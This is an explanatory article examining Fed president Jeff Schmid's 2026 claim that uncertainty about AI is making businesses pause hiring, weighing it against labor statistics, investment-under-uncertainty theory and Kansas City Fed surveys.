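# Jeff Schmid's claim that AI is leading businesses to pause hiring

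## What did Schmid say about AI and hiring?

On Friday 6 March 2026, Jeff Schmid, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said that artificial intelligence was leading some businesses to pause before hiring. His bank is one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States. Earlier that day, the government had reported a loss of 92,000 jobs in February. American employers had hired very few people and laid off few for many months, and economists disagreed about why. Common explanations were retirements, lower immigration and uncertainty about tariffs. Schmid added AI to these, as a cause of delayed hiring rather than of layoffs.

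### The remark of 6 March

Ann Saphir's short Reuters report, *Fed's Schmid says hiring is on pause amid AI, aging*, quotes Schmid twice. In one quotation, he names fiscal policy and the retirement of the baby boomers, and concludes that "we have a real structural thing going on". In the other, about AI, he says that businesses in particular "are starting to pause", and adds, "we're taking a pause before we hire the next person". He says the purpose of the pause is to ask what set of skills the business needs.

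Schmid said that some businesses are holding back from hiring, which surveys and employment figures can in principle confirm. The reason he gave is distinctive because it concerns the job itself. These businesses may well have the money to hire, but they don't yet know what the job will consist of once AI can do part of it. By contrast, a manufacturer waiting to see where tariffs will settle knows what kind of worker it would hire but doubts whether it can afford one. The post stays empty in both cases, so counting hires is not enough to distinguish them. A hiring pause here means a delay in filling a job while the employer decides whether it needs the job done and by whom, rather than a layoff or a permanent cut.

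Schmid's claim about retirements and fiscal policy is separate from his claim about AI. Saphir connected the two, writing that businesses were pausing "even as" an aging population changed the labor market. In the words she quoted, Schmid did not say that aging causes the pause, or that the pause makes the effects of aging worse. He also did not explain, at least in the quotation, how fiscal policy (government taxing and spending) was changing the structure of the labor market. On other occasions he paired retirements with immigration policy, so he may have misspoken when he mentioned fiscal policy.

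The quotation includes no number, industry or company name, and Schmid did not say how long the pause was lasting or how many businesses had told him about it. The word "some" is Saphir's, not Schmid's. She did not name the event where he spoke, and neither did the two market-news services that carried headlines from it. investingLive (2026) and Newsquawk's *Fed's Schmid (2028 Voter, Hawk) says businesses are pausing on hiring* (2026) both reported that he called the strain on the labor market structural, not cyclical. Newsquawk also reported him saying that he would miss Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and that it was probably good that the governors in Washington have more votes than the regional presidents. The mix of subjects and the loose grammar of the AI remark suggest that he was answering questions rather than reading from a text.

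### Schmid and the people he hears from

Schmid began his career in 1981 as an examiner for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and later ran two banks in Omaha. He took over the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City in August 2023. In a November 2025 interview with Steven Davis, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, Schmid said that he was not an economist and that he looked at such questions from the practical standpoint of "a banker and former regulator".

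His bank serves the Tenth District, which covers Colorado, Kansas, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Wyoming, western Missouri and northern New Mexico. Much of what he knows about hiring there comes from conversation. The bank has boards of directors in Kansas City, Denver, Oklahoma City and Omaha, and Schmid told Davis how they report to the bank on their local economies. Advisory councils do the same for particular fields such as farming, energy and community development. He also travels the district to meet business leaders and civic groups. When a government shutdown interrupted the official employment figures in the autumn of 2025, the regional banks relied more on these contacts, and Schmid thought their networks were stronger afterward. The Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular summary of what businesses in each district report, makes public some of what the twelve banks hear.

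This kind of evidence is useful because it comes early. An executive can tell Schmid about a job the company has decided not to advertise, which official statistics on vacancies will not record. But the people on boards and councils are not a random sample of employers. Schmid also told Davis that "everybody wants to talk about ai", and such a popular subject will come up in meetings whether or not it is what decides who gets hired.

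The regional presidents take what they hear to the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. All of them join its discussions, but only the New York president always has a vote, and the others take turns. Schmid had a vote in 2025 and dissented from rate cuts late in the year. He had none in 2026 and his next turn is in 2028, so he contributed his remark to the committee's debate without a vote on the outcome.

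### The labor market that morning

The jobs report of 6 March showed that payrolls fell by 92,000 in February, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 60,000, as Eva Roytburg (2026) reported for Fortune in *The abysmal February jobs report shatters hopes of a labor market recovery*. Unemployment rose to 4.4 percent. Health care, which had supplied most of the job growth in 2025, lost 28,000 jobs after gaining 77,000 in January. The information sector lost 11,000, as did transportation and warehousing, and the federal government lost 10,000.

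Some of the February job loss was noise. About 32,000 of the missing workers were on strike, mostly at the health care provider Kaiser, and returned in time for the March count. Adding them back still leaves a loss of about 60,000. Severe storms in late January may also have lowered the February figure, while mild weather earlier in January and a bad flu season, which brought some health care hiring forward, had probably raised the January figure. Cooper (2026), in *MNI Fed Preview*, a briefing for financial markets, therefore averaged the two months and found that private employers added about 30,000 jobs a month, or about 45,000 with the strikers counted as employed. Later figures were just as volatile. The government revised the February loss to 133,000 and then reported a gain of 178,000 in March, with unemployment down to 4.3 percent, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *178K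 Jobs Added in March, Beating Expectations* (2026).

None of these numbers measures hiring. The change in payrolls is the number of people who started jobs minus the number who left them, so a strike, a wave of retirements or a round of layoffs can lower it even if no employer has paused hiring. The hires rate, which is the number of workers hired in a month as a percentage of all employees, bears more directly on Schmid's claim. The loss of 92,000 jobs does not confirm the remark he made on the same day. Roytburg noted that the report contained little information about job cuts due to AI. It also contained little about hiring delays due to AI.

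In the months before February, the labor market was "low-hire, low-fire", meaning that employers took on few workers but also let few go. People who had work mostly kept it, and people who were looking struggled to get in. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, called this "a bit of a weird duck" in a February interview that appears in Employ America's *FedViews and Fedspeak Monitor* (2026), pointing out that when a recession begins, hiring is low and layoffs are high. He attributed the combination largely to businesses waiting to see what would happen, and said the executives he spoke to wanted to know what "the rules of the road" were going to be. Schmid also described businesses waiting, but the uncertainty in Goolsbee's account is mainly about government policy. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed, whom Cooper quoted, stressed the danger that with so little hiring, the market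 has no cushion if layoffs pick up.

Unemployment had stayed fairly low through all this because the economy did not need many new jobs. Economists call the number of jobs it must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady "breakeven job growth". That number is high when the working-age population grows quickly and falls when many people retire and few immigrants arrive. Daly was using a figure of only 30,000 a month.

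Schmid called the situation "structural". Cyclical weakness is a temporary shortfall in spending and hiring that lower interest rates can help reverse. Structural change lasts. A retired machinist, for example, does not return to the factory when demand recovers. Aging is clearly structural, and new technology can be too, once it has altered which jobs exist and what they require. A pause is harder to classify, because an employer still working out what skills it needs has not yet changed anything for good and might start hiring again next quarter. So even if AI is a structural force, the delay Schmid described could be temporary, as he had said four months earlier.

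### What he had said before, and what he said afterward

Schmid had already described a pause in October 2025, apparently without attributing it to AI. On 6 October he said that he was seeing a pause in labor conditions and that businesses were trying to delay hiring "to get through the current situation", according to investingLive's *Fed's Schmid*. He did not explain the situation in the remarks reported there, but the site's writer took it as a diplomatic reference to White House policy. In a speech to an association of financial analysts in Kansas City the same day, he noted that job growth had slowed to about 25,000 a month since April, from above 200,000 a month over the previous three years, and that health care and social assistance accounted for almost two-thirds of the past year's new jobs, according to the prepared text, Schmid (2025), *The Federal Reserve, Economic Outlook and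 Monetary Policy*. He mentioned AI in the speech only as a reason for heavy spending on software and computing equipment.

By November, Schmid had linked AI to hiring. In a Denver speech, he said the stresses in the labor market were more likely than not due to "structural changes in technology and immigration policy", according to Stocktwits' *Fed’s Jeffrey Schmid Warns Rate Cuts Could Have Long-Lasting Impact On Inflation* (2025). A week later, he told Davis about three influences on the labor market: baby boomers leaving work at a rate of about 4 million a year, immigration policy that was removing perhaps another 1 to 2 million, and a "pausing" that he was hearing about almost continually, as businesses tried to work out what they could do with AI before they hired. He said this was happening in manufacturing and finance, which is more detail than Reuters published in March.

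Schmid also forecast that the pausing would "somewhat" reverse during the first two or three quarters of 2026. In March, well into the first of those quarters, he said that businesses "are starting to pause". He may have been speaking loosely, or hearing about the pause from employers who had not mentioned it before. Either way, the remark gives no sign that the reversal had begun.

The interview also helps clarify who "we" might be in "we're taking a pause". Schmid told Davis that the Kansas City Fed had committed to cutting its staff by 10 percent over the next couple of years, and that this had started a conversation inside the bank about using AI and retraining people for other work. He did not think AI would replace the workforce, but said it would take over some tasks and free people for others. When he talked in March about stopping to ask what skills the next hire should have, he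 could equally have been speaking for the businesses he meets or describing his own employer.

On 11 February 2026, Schmid told business leaders in New Mexico that the country would need "elements of AI to bolster the lower workforce numbers". The Albuquerque Journal used the remark in its headline, *Fed’s Schmid tells Albuquerque leaders AI could ‘bolster’ workforce*. He estimated that retirements and immigration policy were together taking 400,000 jobs out of the market each month. He presumably meant workers rather than jobs, and the figure roughly matches the annual numbers he had given Davis. However, the retirement portion counts people who leave work without subtracting the young people who enter it.

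This and the view of AI he gave in March can both be true, although they sound different. An economy short of workers may come to depend on AI over ten years, while individual businesses hesitate to hire this year because they do not know how to divide the work between software and staff. In Albuquerque he also asked what the jobs of the future would be, and said that schools and training programs would have to prepare people for different work from what they do now. An employer that pauses to ask what skills it needs faces the same question when filling a single job.

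Schmid did not sound alarmed about this. On 25 February he told the Economic Club of Colorado that "we're in a pretty good place for employment", according to Employ America. In a 3 March speech published by the Kansas City Fed, he said that falling immigration and rising retirements had balanced much of the slowdown in hiring.

Schmid next discussed the labor market in detail on 31 March, in a speech to the Rotary Club of Oklahoma City. The prepared text from the Kansas City Fed does not repeat the claim about AI and hiring. He acknowledged "the very low pace of hiring" and said that job growth had averaged nearly zero over six months. He explained that the working-age population had barely grown, so the economy needed few new jobs to keep unemployment stable, and the labor market remained "broadly in balance". He again spoke of structural change, this time attributing it to aging and slower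 growth of the labor force. He named AI as a driver of business investment, but played down the popular view that it explained rising productivity. He said research by his staff pointed to other factors as probably more important, including the fall in labor market churn.

Schmid linked AI to a hiring pause when he was talking freely, in the November interview and in the remark that Reuters reported. He did not make that link in the prepared texts of 6 October and 31 March, where he set out his view of the labor market at length. He came closest in the Denver speech, but there he spoke of technology in general. Leaving the point out of a speech is not the same as withdrawing it, and he had limited time in front of the Rotary Club. The pattern is what one might expect if he keeps hearing about the pause from businesses but cannot yet put a number on it.

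Schmid does not seem to have returned to the claim since. His speech on 29 May, published by the Kansas City Fed, was about the importance of regional voices in central banking. At the start of October, at a conference on rural investment in North Carolina, he told the news site Axios that the economy was like a seven-layer dip with too many beans, meaning AI and data centers. He was talking about lopsided investment at a time of rising long-term interest rates. The local blog Tony's Kansas City reprinted the comparison in *KC Fed Honcho Explains AI & Interest Rate Fear* (2026). On 6 October 2026, he said that the labor market was still in a good place, according to the German-language report *Schmid von der Fed warnt, dass der Kampf gegen die Inflation* (2026).

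## Why would uncertainty about AI make a business wait to hire?

A business can do better by waiting to hire even when it expects to make money from a new employee. This happens when it could not recover the cost of a bad hire and expects to learn fairly soon whether the hire would be bad. Economists call the gain from delaying the "option value of waiting". An employer that doesn't know which tasks AI will be doing in a year may be in this position. Schmid did not use the term, but a business that stops to ask what skills it needs before filling a job is behaving much as the theory predicts.

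### From machines to workers

Economists first worked out the idea for machines and factories. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, wanted to explain why business investment swings so widely between booms and recessions. He argued that a company unable to undo an investment has to weigh the extra returns from starting early against what it would learn by waiting. Under a rule in the earlier working paper, Bernanke (1980), the company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

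Under this rule, expected profit is a poor guide to timing, because a project with a small expected profit may be worth starting today while one with a very large expected profit is worth postponing. A more profitable best case doesn't shorten the wait, since a company that waits can still invest if the news is good. The rule also applies to companies that don't mind risk.

Bernanke's main example was an oil cartel that might not last. Companies can buy energy-hungry machines, which earn more if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving ones, which earn more if it survives. Either kind earns more than idle money, but companies may buy neither for a while because they cannot turn one kind into the other. Bernanke called this an investment "pause". It ends when the cartel has lasted so long that people expect it to continue, and companies then rush to buy energy-saving machines with the money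 they saved.

The companies in this example know they want machines but not which kind. In February 2026, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed described employers with a similar problem. They were waiting to see how AI would develop and worried about hiring the "wrong workers" rather than too many, according to Axios' *How the San Francisco Fed is seeing AI reshape hiring* (2026). But many chief executives told Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, that they were pausing to assess which jobs AI could replace or transform, GlobeSt (2026) reported. Some of them presumably doubted whether the job would exist at all.

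The idea later spread well beyond Bernanke's case, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* became a standard reference. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper that models how companies adopt AI, summarizes this literature: a company should generally require more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible decision.

Hiring is easier to reverse than building a factory, but an employer cannot recover the money it spends on recruiting and training, and it may owe severance pay if it dismisses someone. *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) therefore models companies that pay to change their workforce as well as their equipment. These companies hire only when business is good enough and dismiss people only when it is bad enough. They do neither when conditions fall between those two points, and greater uncertainty widens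 that range at both ends. An economy full of such companies would have few hires and few layoffs, as the American labor market did before Schmid spoke.

Bloom used the model to simulate a sudden, temporary doubling of uncertainty. Most companies stopped hiring, while workers kept leaving through retirement and other ordinary departures, so employment fell. Wages would have had to fall temporarily by 25 percent to keep companies as willing to hire as before. Once the uncertainty faded, companies hired faster than usual to make up the shortfall, and employment was back near its trend after about six months. Bloom found a similar drop and recovery in actual employment after jumps in stock-market volatility, such as the one after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those shocks were brief, and he assumed that half the extra uncertainty would disappear within two months, but uncertainty about AI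 may last longer.

### An example with numbers

The figures here are invented, and they ignore discounting (counting future money as worth less than money today). A company can hire an analyst now or wait a year to decide. Hiring costs $20,000 whenever it happens. In the first year, the analyst would bring in $15,000 more than the company pays in wages. At the end of that year, the company learns whether it still needs the role now that AI can do some of the work. There is a 50% chance that it does, in which case the analyst is worth another $60,000 in later years. If it doesn't, the company pays $20,000 to dismiss the analyst.

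| | Company still needs the role | Company no longer needs it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire now | −20,000 + 15,000 + 60,000 = $55,000 | −20,000 + 15,000 − 20,000 = −$25,000 | $15,000 |
| Wait a year | −20,000 + 60,000 = $40,000 | $0, because it does not hire | $20,000 |

Hiring now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth $5,000 more because the company avoids the bad case in exchange for giving up the first year's $15,000.

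The company waits because the analyst's later value is uncertain, not because the expected return is low. If it were certain that the later value would be $20,000, the average of the two outcomes above, it would hire at once. Hiring now would still be worth $15,000, while waiting would be worth nothing, because the company would pay $20,000 next year to gain $20,000.

Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Waiting would cost the company the first year's $15,000 surplus. Hiring now carries a 50 percent chance of losing the $40,000 it costs to hire and then dismiss someone, which is an expected loss of $20,000. So the company should hire now only if the first-year surplus is above $20,000, as it might well be at a busy company with orders it cannot fill. Raising the good outcome from $60,000 to $100,000 would add $20,000 to the expected value of both choices, so the company would still wait.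 It would hire now if it thought the role had more than a 62.5 percent chance of surviving.

### Shin's account of a labor market on pause

Yongseok Shin, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis and a research fellow at the St. Louis Fed, applied similar reasoning to the whole American labor market three weeks before Schmid's remark. He told the news service MNI that employers were waiting to see how AI would change work, and that this explained the weak hiring better than the business cycle did. He said the pause might last several months or even a year (*US Labor Market 'On Pause' Amid AI Uncertainty*, MNI, 13 February 2026).

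Shin conceded that there was no definitive proof that AI was displacing workers, but he said, "People feel like it's coming, and that's actually slowing down their hiring." The option value of waiting also depends on what AI might do later, so the company in the example waits even though AI has not yet taken over any of the analyst's work.

Schmid also said that a chief executive who finds AI disappointing would probably not want to be the first to call it overblown and start hiring. That executive already knows enough about AI to decide and is waiting for other executives to act first. If many companies behave like this, hiring could stay low after most of them have privately made up their minds about AI, then recover quickly once a few start hiring.

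Shin worried most about young people. Experienced workers were using AI to train themselves, according to early results from a survey he was conducting, and he thought that combining AI with knowledge of a field made people especially productive. Young workers may be good with AI, but they don't yet have that knowledge and will struggle to gain it if nobody hires them. Even a temporary pause could harm graduates, because those who miss a first job may not easily make up for it a year later. Shin's survey covered what workers do with AI, so it doesn't establish why employers are holding back, and his explanation for that was an economist's interpretation of the evidence.

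### How to tell a pause from other reasons for not hiring

Employers could also be hiring less because AI already does the work, because they want a smaller staff, or because they cannot find people with the right skills. The table lists what one would expect to see in each case.

| | Vacancies | Layoffs | Skills required | Later hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Fall | Stay low, as dismissals are also costly to reverse | Undecided until hiring resumes | Recovers, perhaps in a burst, possibly for different jobs |
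| Replacement by AI | Fall in jobs that AI can do | May rise | Shift toward work AI does poorly | Does not recover in those jobs |
| Not refilling vacated jobs | Fall, as departures no longer lead to advertisements | Stay low | Need not change | Resumes once the staff is small enough, without making up the lost jobs |
| Search for different skills | Stay open longer | Need not change | Change immediately | Continues throughout, but goes to different people |

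Employers may leave a vacated job empty for several reasons. A company that is pausing may do so until it knows more, while one that has handed the work to AI may do so for good. For the first few months, vacancies and layoffs would look the same at both companies, but the one that was pausing will start hiring again when the uncertainty clears. Some managers may also call a permanent cut a pause because it sounds gentler, but they aren't preserving an option if they don't intend to revisit the decision.

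Employers searching for different skills are easier to detect because they do advertise, and their advertisements should stay up longer if they cannot find suitable people. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, used this test on large companies that had adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. The companies posted fewer technical jobs, but the advertisements did not stay open longer and departures did not change. They concluded that the companies wanted fewer new technical workers. They also found that new hires in experienced software engineering jobs were better qualified than before, so a change in skills can accompany a fall in demand. But this test cannot distinguish replacement from a pause, because in both cases the employer may never post the job.

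Schmid's remark fits partly into two rows of the table. Asking what skills the next employee should have could be the start of a search for different people, but "taking a pause" means the search has not begun. If he was right about the businesses he had in mind, their vacancies should first fall and later return with different requirements, as the companies in Bernanke's example eventually bought energy-saving machines.

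### Why waiting might not pay

An employer can often make hiring reversible by taking on temporary staff or contractors, or it can give existing employees more hours. Either way, it can cut back if AI takes over the work. In the worked example, without the $20,000 dismissal cost, hiring now would be worth $25,000 on average and waiting would still be worth $20,000, so the employer would hire now. Ordinary turnover has a similar effect, because a company that no longer needs a role can wait for the person in it to leave. But this helps less when few people quit, and Shin thought that fear of losing jobs to AI was one reason the quit rate was unusually low.

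Estimates of the cost of changing a workforce vary widely. Bloom put the cost of hiring or dismissing one worker at 1.8 percent of annual wages, or about five working days' pay. He added a disruption cost of about six days' sales, regardless of how many people the company hires. An older estimate in his comparison ranges from 8 percent of annual wages for unskilled workers to 25 percent for skilled ones. For a skilled worker earning $80,000, the cost would be $1,440 by Bloom's per-worker estimate and $20,000 by the older one. The higher figure makes a pause much easier to justify, so the theory is more convincing for specialists who need long training than for jobs that a business can fill in a week.

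Waiting also has a cost, which in the example is the lost first-year surplus. That cost is likely to rise as a pause continues, because people keep leaving and those who remain have more to do. Competition can raise it further. Den Haan, Freund and Rendahl (2021) showed in *Volatile Hiring* that the option value of waiting disappears in the standard economic model of job search, where new employers are free to enter the market, because a business gains nothing by saving an opportunity that others can take first. The option value returns in their model when the number of potential employers is limited and some are more productive than others, which is arguably closer to real life.

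*Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares waiting, deploying AI fully and running a small trial. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own work, while a trial teaches it something at limited cost. The same reasoning applies to hiring. An employer unsure how to divide a job between an analyst and software could hire one analyst on a short contract to find out, rather than leave five posts empty. A hiring pause makes most sense if the business is running trials in the meantime.

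The hardest objection to answer is that the uncertainty may never clear. Bernanke noted that a company has no reason to delay if the uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon. In the example, a company that would know no more next year than it does today should hire now, because by waiting it would lose the first year's surplus. Juan Reyes, an economist at King's College London, argues in a policy brief, *Uncertainty* (2026), that uncertainty about AI is roughly of this kind. He writes that an election or a regulatory ruling settles a question, whereas each advance in AI can raise new ones.

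Bloom's results point the other way. When he made the higher uncertainty permanent in his model, companies became even more reluctant to hire or fire. The two results are compatible because conditions in Bloom's model keep changing and companies see the changes as they happen, so companies always learn something by waiting, even though the future never becomes clear. Waiting seems to resolve some of the uncertainty about AI, but not all of it. A business can discover within months whether today's software handles its invoices, but it can't learn by waiting what the software of 2030 will do. Testing today's software is therefore a good reason for a short pause, but uncertainty about future software is a poor reason for a long one. If employers keep waiting because each new AI model raises new questions, the simultaneous catch-up in hiring that occurs in Bloom's simulation may never happen.

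### An attempt to measure AI uncertainty

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Reyes also tried to measure how this uncertainty affects the economy. He built a monthly index by counting newspaper articles that mentioned AI, the economy and uncertainty together. He estimated that when the index rose unexpectedly, hours worked in the United States fell by nearly 0.2 percent and hourly earnings by about 0.1 percent, while employment hardly changed. Uncertainty about AI accounted for 18.5 percent of the unpredictable variation in hours over two years, but only 1.9 percent of that in employment.

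Reyes concludes that AI uncertainty does not work mainly by making companies postpone hiring, which counts against the idea of a widespread hiring pause. He suggests that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power over pay, and that companies cut hours first because replacing trained staff is expensive.

The finding is weaker evidence against Schmid's claim than it appears. The data end in April 2025, about six months before he began to talk about a pause, and they cover employment rather than hiring. If fewer people quit, a company can hire much less and keep the same number of staff. The estimates are also sensitive to how Reyes measured uncertainty. To separate it from general excitement about AI, he removed the part of the index that moved with all economic news about AI, which made up 99 percent of the variation. When he instead used only the months in which the index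 was exceptionally high, wages barely changed and employment rose briefly.

Reyes found that after a rise in AI uncertainty, employment fell the most and for the longest in the information sector, followed by finance and professional and business services. Finance is also one of the two industries where Schmid had heard about the pause.

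## What did businesses in Schmid's own region report?

Before Schmid's remark, businesses that his own bank surveyed blamed slow hiring on weak sales more often than on anything else, and very few said that AI had reduced their need for workers. The Kansas City Fed published some of these answers in February 2026 in *Hiring in Oklahoma Slows, but Unemployment Remains Low*, a study of one of the seven states in its district. Cowley and Farha (2026) concluded that the business cycle had so far slowed hiring more than any structural fall in the need for labor. A few weeks later, Schmid stressed structural causes. The study gives its authors' views rather than the bank's, but Cortney Cowley runs the bank's Oklahoma City branch and presents its monthly business surveys.

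### Why Oklahoma's employers were hiring less

Hiring in Oklahoma had slowed sharply. The hires rate peaked at just over 5.5 percent in 2022, when oil and other commodities were expensive, and fell to 3.1 percent in the second half of 2025. It ended the year below the national rate, which it normally exceeds. Yet unemployment was about 3.6 percent in December, compared with 4.4 percent nationally, because most employers were keeping the workers they had.

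To find out why hiring was so low, Cowley and Farha used special questions that the bank adds to its surveys of manufacturers and service companies. In November 2025, the bank asked companies what most restrained their hiring plans. Nearly a third of the Oklahoma companies named low expected sales growth, and nearly a fifth named uncertainty. Sixteen percent said they could not find workers with the right skills, down from more than 30 percent in November 2019, when hiring was also low.

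An employer pausing because of AI would probably have chosen uncertainty, but so would one worried about tariffs or the price of oil. Uncertainty about AI was therefore probably the main restraint for well under a fifth of companies. The published figures cover only each company's top restraint, so they would miss doubts about AI at a business held back mainly by weak sales.

Other answers from November suggest that some employers were holding back. In the previous three months, 71 percent of the companies had not reduced their headcount, including 27 percent that had cut working hours or job openings instead. Most of those that shrank did so by not replacing people who left. Cowley and Farha interpreted the figures to mean that companies were "potentially reevaluating specific roles as they are vacated", which is very close to what Schmid described, but they did not connect this to AI.

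In January 2026, the bank asked companies directly about AI. In Oklahoma, 38 percent said they used it to make existing workers more productive, and 5 percent said they used it as a substitute for labor where hiring was difficult. Most of the others said AI was not part of their labor strategy. The bank also asked how "structural factors", as opposed to short-term economic conditions, had changed each company's demand for labor over the past year. Nearly two-thirds reported little or no change, and 14 percent wanted more workers. None reported wanting fewer because of automation or AI. This is consistent with 5 percent using AI as a substitute, because a company that uses AI to cover a job it cannot fill may still want to hire someone.

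Two less common answers to the January question come closest to Schmid's remark. Nine percent of the companies had shifted their demand toward different skills or roles, so they may already have worked out what skills they needed. Seven percent were uncertain or still evaluating the effects, and may still have been deciding what skills they needed.

Neither answer proves that AI was causing a pause. The question covered every kind of structural change, so a company could have been evaluating a reorganization or the retirement of many of its machinists. None of the options mentioned delay. A company can keep hiring while unsure how AI will affect its work, and one that wants different skills may already be advertising for them. A business that had frozen a vacancy while it considered AI might even have answered "little to no" structural change, because it had not yet decided to change anything.

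These percentages probably come from a small number of companies. Cowley and Farha did not report how many Oklahoma companies answered, but the rounded figures would fit a sample as small as 43, in which case the 7 percent would be three companies. Oklahoma is also unusual because its hiring tends to rise and fall with oil prices and drilling.

### The same question in all seven states

The Oklahoma answers came from surveys that the bank ran across the whole district from 14 to 20 January. The Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Services Activity Rose Modestly in January* (2026) covers 106 responses from service companies, and its *Tenth District Manufacturing Activity Was Unchanged in January* (2026) covers 113 from manufacturers. The table compares the district results with Oklahoma's.

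| Structural change in demand for labor over the past year | Oklahoma | Services, seven states | Manufacturing, seven states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | about 63% | 61% | 57% |
| More workers wanted | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| Fewer workers wanted, for any structural reason | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Different skills or roles wanted | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| Uncertain or still evaluating | 7% | 4% | 6% |

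Oklahoma was fairly typical. Across the district, about 11 of the 219 businesses were still evaluating the effects of structural change, and about 15 had shifted toward different skills or roles. Even if AI was the reason in every case, together they make up about one business in eight. Schmid's phrase "businesses in particular" is vague enough to cover a group that small, but such a group could hardly account for most of the slowdown in hiring.

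For the district as a whole, the bank's summaries group companies that wanted fewer workers because of AI with those that had reorganized. In its charts, which appear to rank the answers by size, automation or AI comes last in both surveys. If the charts do rank them that way, at most 4 percent of service companies and 6 percent of manufacturers had reduced their demand for labor for that reason. The bank also asked companies about their worries for 2026, using a list that did not include AI. The most common worry was weak domestic demand, which 36 percent of service companies and 39 percent of manufacturers named.

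The monthly figures in the services survey fit Schmid's account better. The bank's index of expected employment is the share of companies that expect to have more workers in six months minus the share that expect to have fewer, seasonally adjusted. Its index of expected sales is calculated the same way. From January to June 2025, the sales index averaged 16 and the employment index 13. From August 2025 to January 2026, the sales index again averaged 16, but the employment index averaged about zero, meaning that about as many companies expected to have fewer workers as expected to have more.

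Weak expected sales cannot easily explain that change. A pause over AI could, but so could rising productivity, pressure to cut costs or a belief that suitable workers would be hard to find. The manufacturers' index of expected employment rose instead, from an average of about 6 in the first half of 2025 to about 10 from August to January, although it dropped from 17 to 3 in January. Manufacturing was one of the two industries in which Schmid said he was hearing about the pause, so if it was widespread there, one would expect weaker hiring plans before January.

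### Two days before the remark

The bank also collects less structured evidence for the Beige Book. In November 2025, employment in the district had edged down as people left and employers did not replace them, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2025). Business leaders still expected hiring to pick up in 2026, according to a passage quoted by Fortune (2025). But in slides on the 2026 outlook, the Kansas City Fed noted that businesses now expected their employment to stay mostly unchanged, though more had planned to add staff a few months earlier.

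The Kansas City Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026), published on 4 March, two days before Schmid spoke, found that about a quarter of survey respondents named labor supply as their top concern. Companies were increasingly investing in AI and other technology in response. Most of the bank's contacts were using these tools to coordinate work and remove bottlenecks rather than to replace people. Several said that productivity gains were allowing employees to move into more valuable and better-paid roles.

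This part of the report resembles Schmid's February comment in New Mexico about using AI to make up for a shortage of workers. It gives little support to his remark about a hiring pause, because these employers had found a use for AI and were trying to get more done with the staff available.

The bank then added that employers' expected need for workers over the next six months was still weakening "as labor substitution options increase". This is the closest the district's published evidence comes to linking AI with weaker hiring plans. But the sentence is about substitutes for labor, while Schmid was talking about employers who did not know what skills to look for. It is also unclear whether the substitutes were causing the weaker demand for workers or just becoming available at the same time. The same report described soft customer demand, slower new orders for manufacturers and weaker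 expectations of growth, any of which could make a company plan to hire less.

### From April to November

After March, the bank's contacts described several ways that AI or a search for better skills was affecting work in the district, but none was quite the pause that Schmid had described. On 15 April, the Kansas City Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026) described flat employment and companies trying to get more out of their existing staff, particularly in the back office. One employer said that when someone quit, it tended to hire a more skilled replacement for the same pay. Two manufacturers were relying more on overtime to meet higher demand. A company might do this to avoid committing to a new employee, but overtime is also a normal response to a rise in orders that may not last. The bank did not mention AI in its account of the labor market that month.

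The Kansas City Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026) of 3 June reported that scarce and expensive labor was encouraging companies to move back-office and professional jobs to cheaper countries. Several companies said that foreign providers had adopted AI faster and become more competitive in accounting, medical transcription and database management. If a Kansas City company sends its bookkeeping overseas, it may stop hiring bookkeepers at home, partly because of AI. But that company has already made its decision, so the local job is unlikely to return when the company understands AI better.

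By the summer, many employers wanted to hire. In its *Beige Book Report* of 15 July, the bank described slight employment growth, led by manufacturers that were competing for machine operators and welders. One employer said that workers would change jobs for as little as an extra dollar an hour. The report mentioned AI only in connection with software that screens job applications, which jobseekers were finding harder to get past. Companies were also becoming more willing to go ahead with strategic investments, so the general caution of the previous months seemed to be lifting.

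The report of 2 September is the hardest to reconcile with a widespread hiring pause. Employment was roughly flat, as it had been in the spring, but the Kansas City Fed reported that demand for labor had strengthened and that companies could not find enough workers. Hiring difficulties had spread across occupations and industries, and several companies had fewer staff than they wanted. Some were considering a second round of pay increases that year. These companies were trying to fill their empty jobs, whereas a company that pauses hiring leaves them empty by choice. The bank did not mention AI in its discussion of labor.

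Figures for the Kansas City area also suggest that a shrinking workforce was a problem. *Kansas City's job market by the numbers* (White, 2026) reports that the region added an estimated 12,800 jobs in 2026, nearly three times as many as in 2025, while its labor force fell by about 12,300 people. These figures support Schmid's comments about the changing structure of the labor market more than his comments about AI. However, a net gain in jobs does not rule out hiring pauses at individual companies.

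On 25 November 2026, the bank finally reported a problem similar to the skills question Schmid had raised in March. Employers increasingly noticed a mismatch between workers' skills and the requirements of new jobs involving AI, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Tenth District Beige Book* (2026). More people were applying for jobs, but a growing share lacked the necessary training or qualifications. Most companies said they were teaching existing employees to work alongside AI tools, and that AI had had little effect on the size of their workforce.

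Employers who were asking in March what skills they needed might well be advertising for AI skills by November. The November report therefore fits the end of a pause, when vacancies return with different requirements, but it fits equally well if those employers had never paused and had only changed their requirements as they adopted AI. Most companies were keeping their headcount steady and expected it to stay the same over the next year, so there was no sign of the burst of hiring that might follow a pause.

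### What Schmid could have heard first

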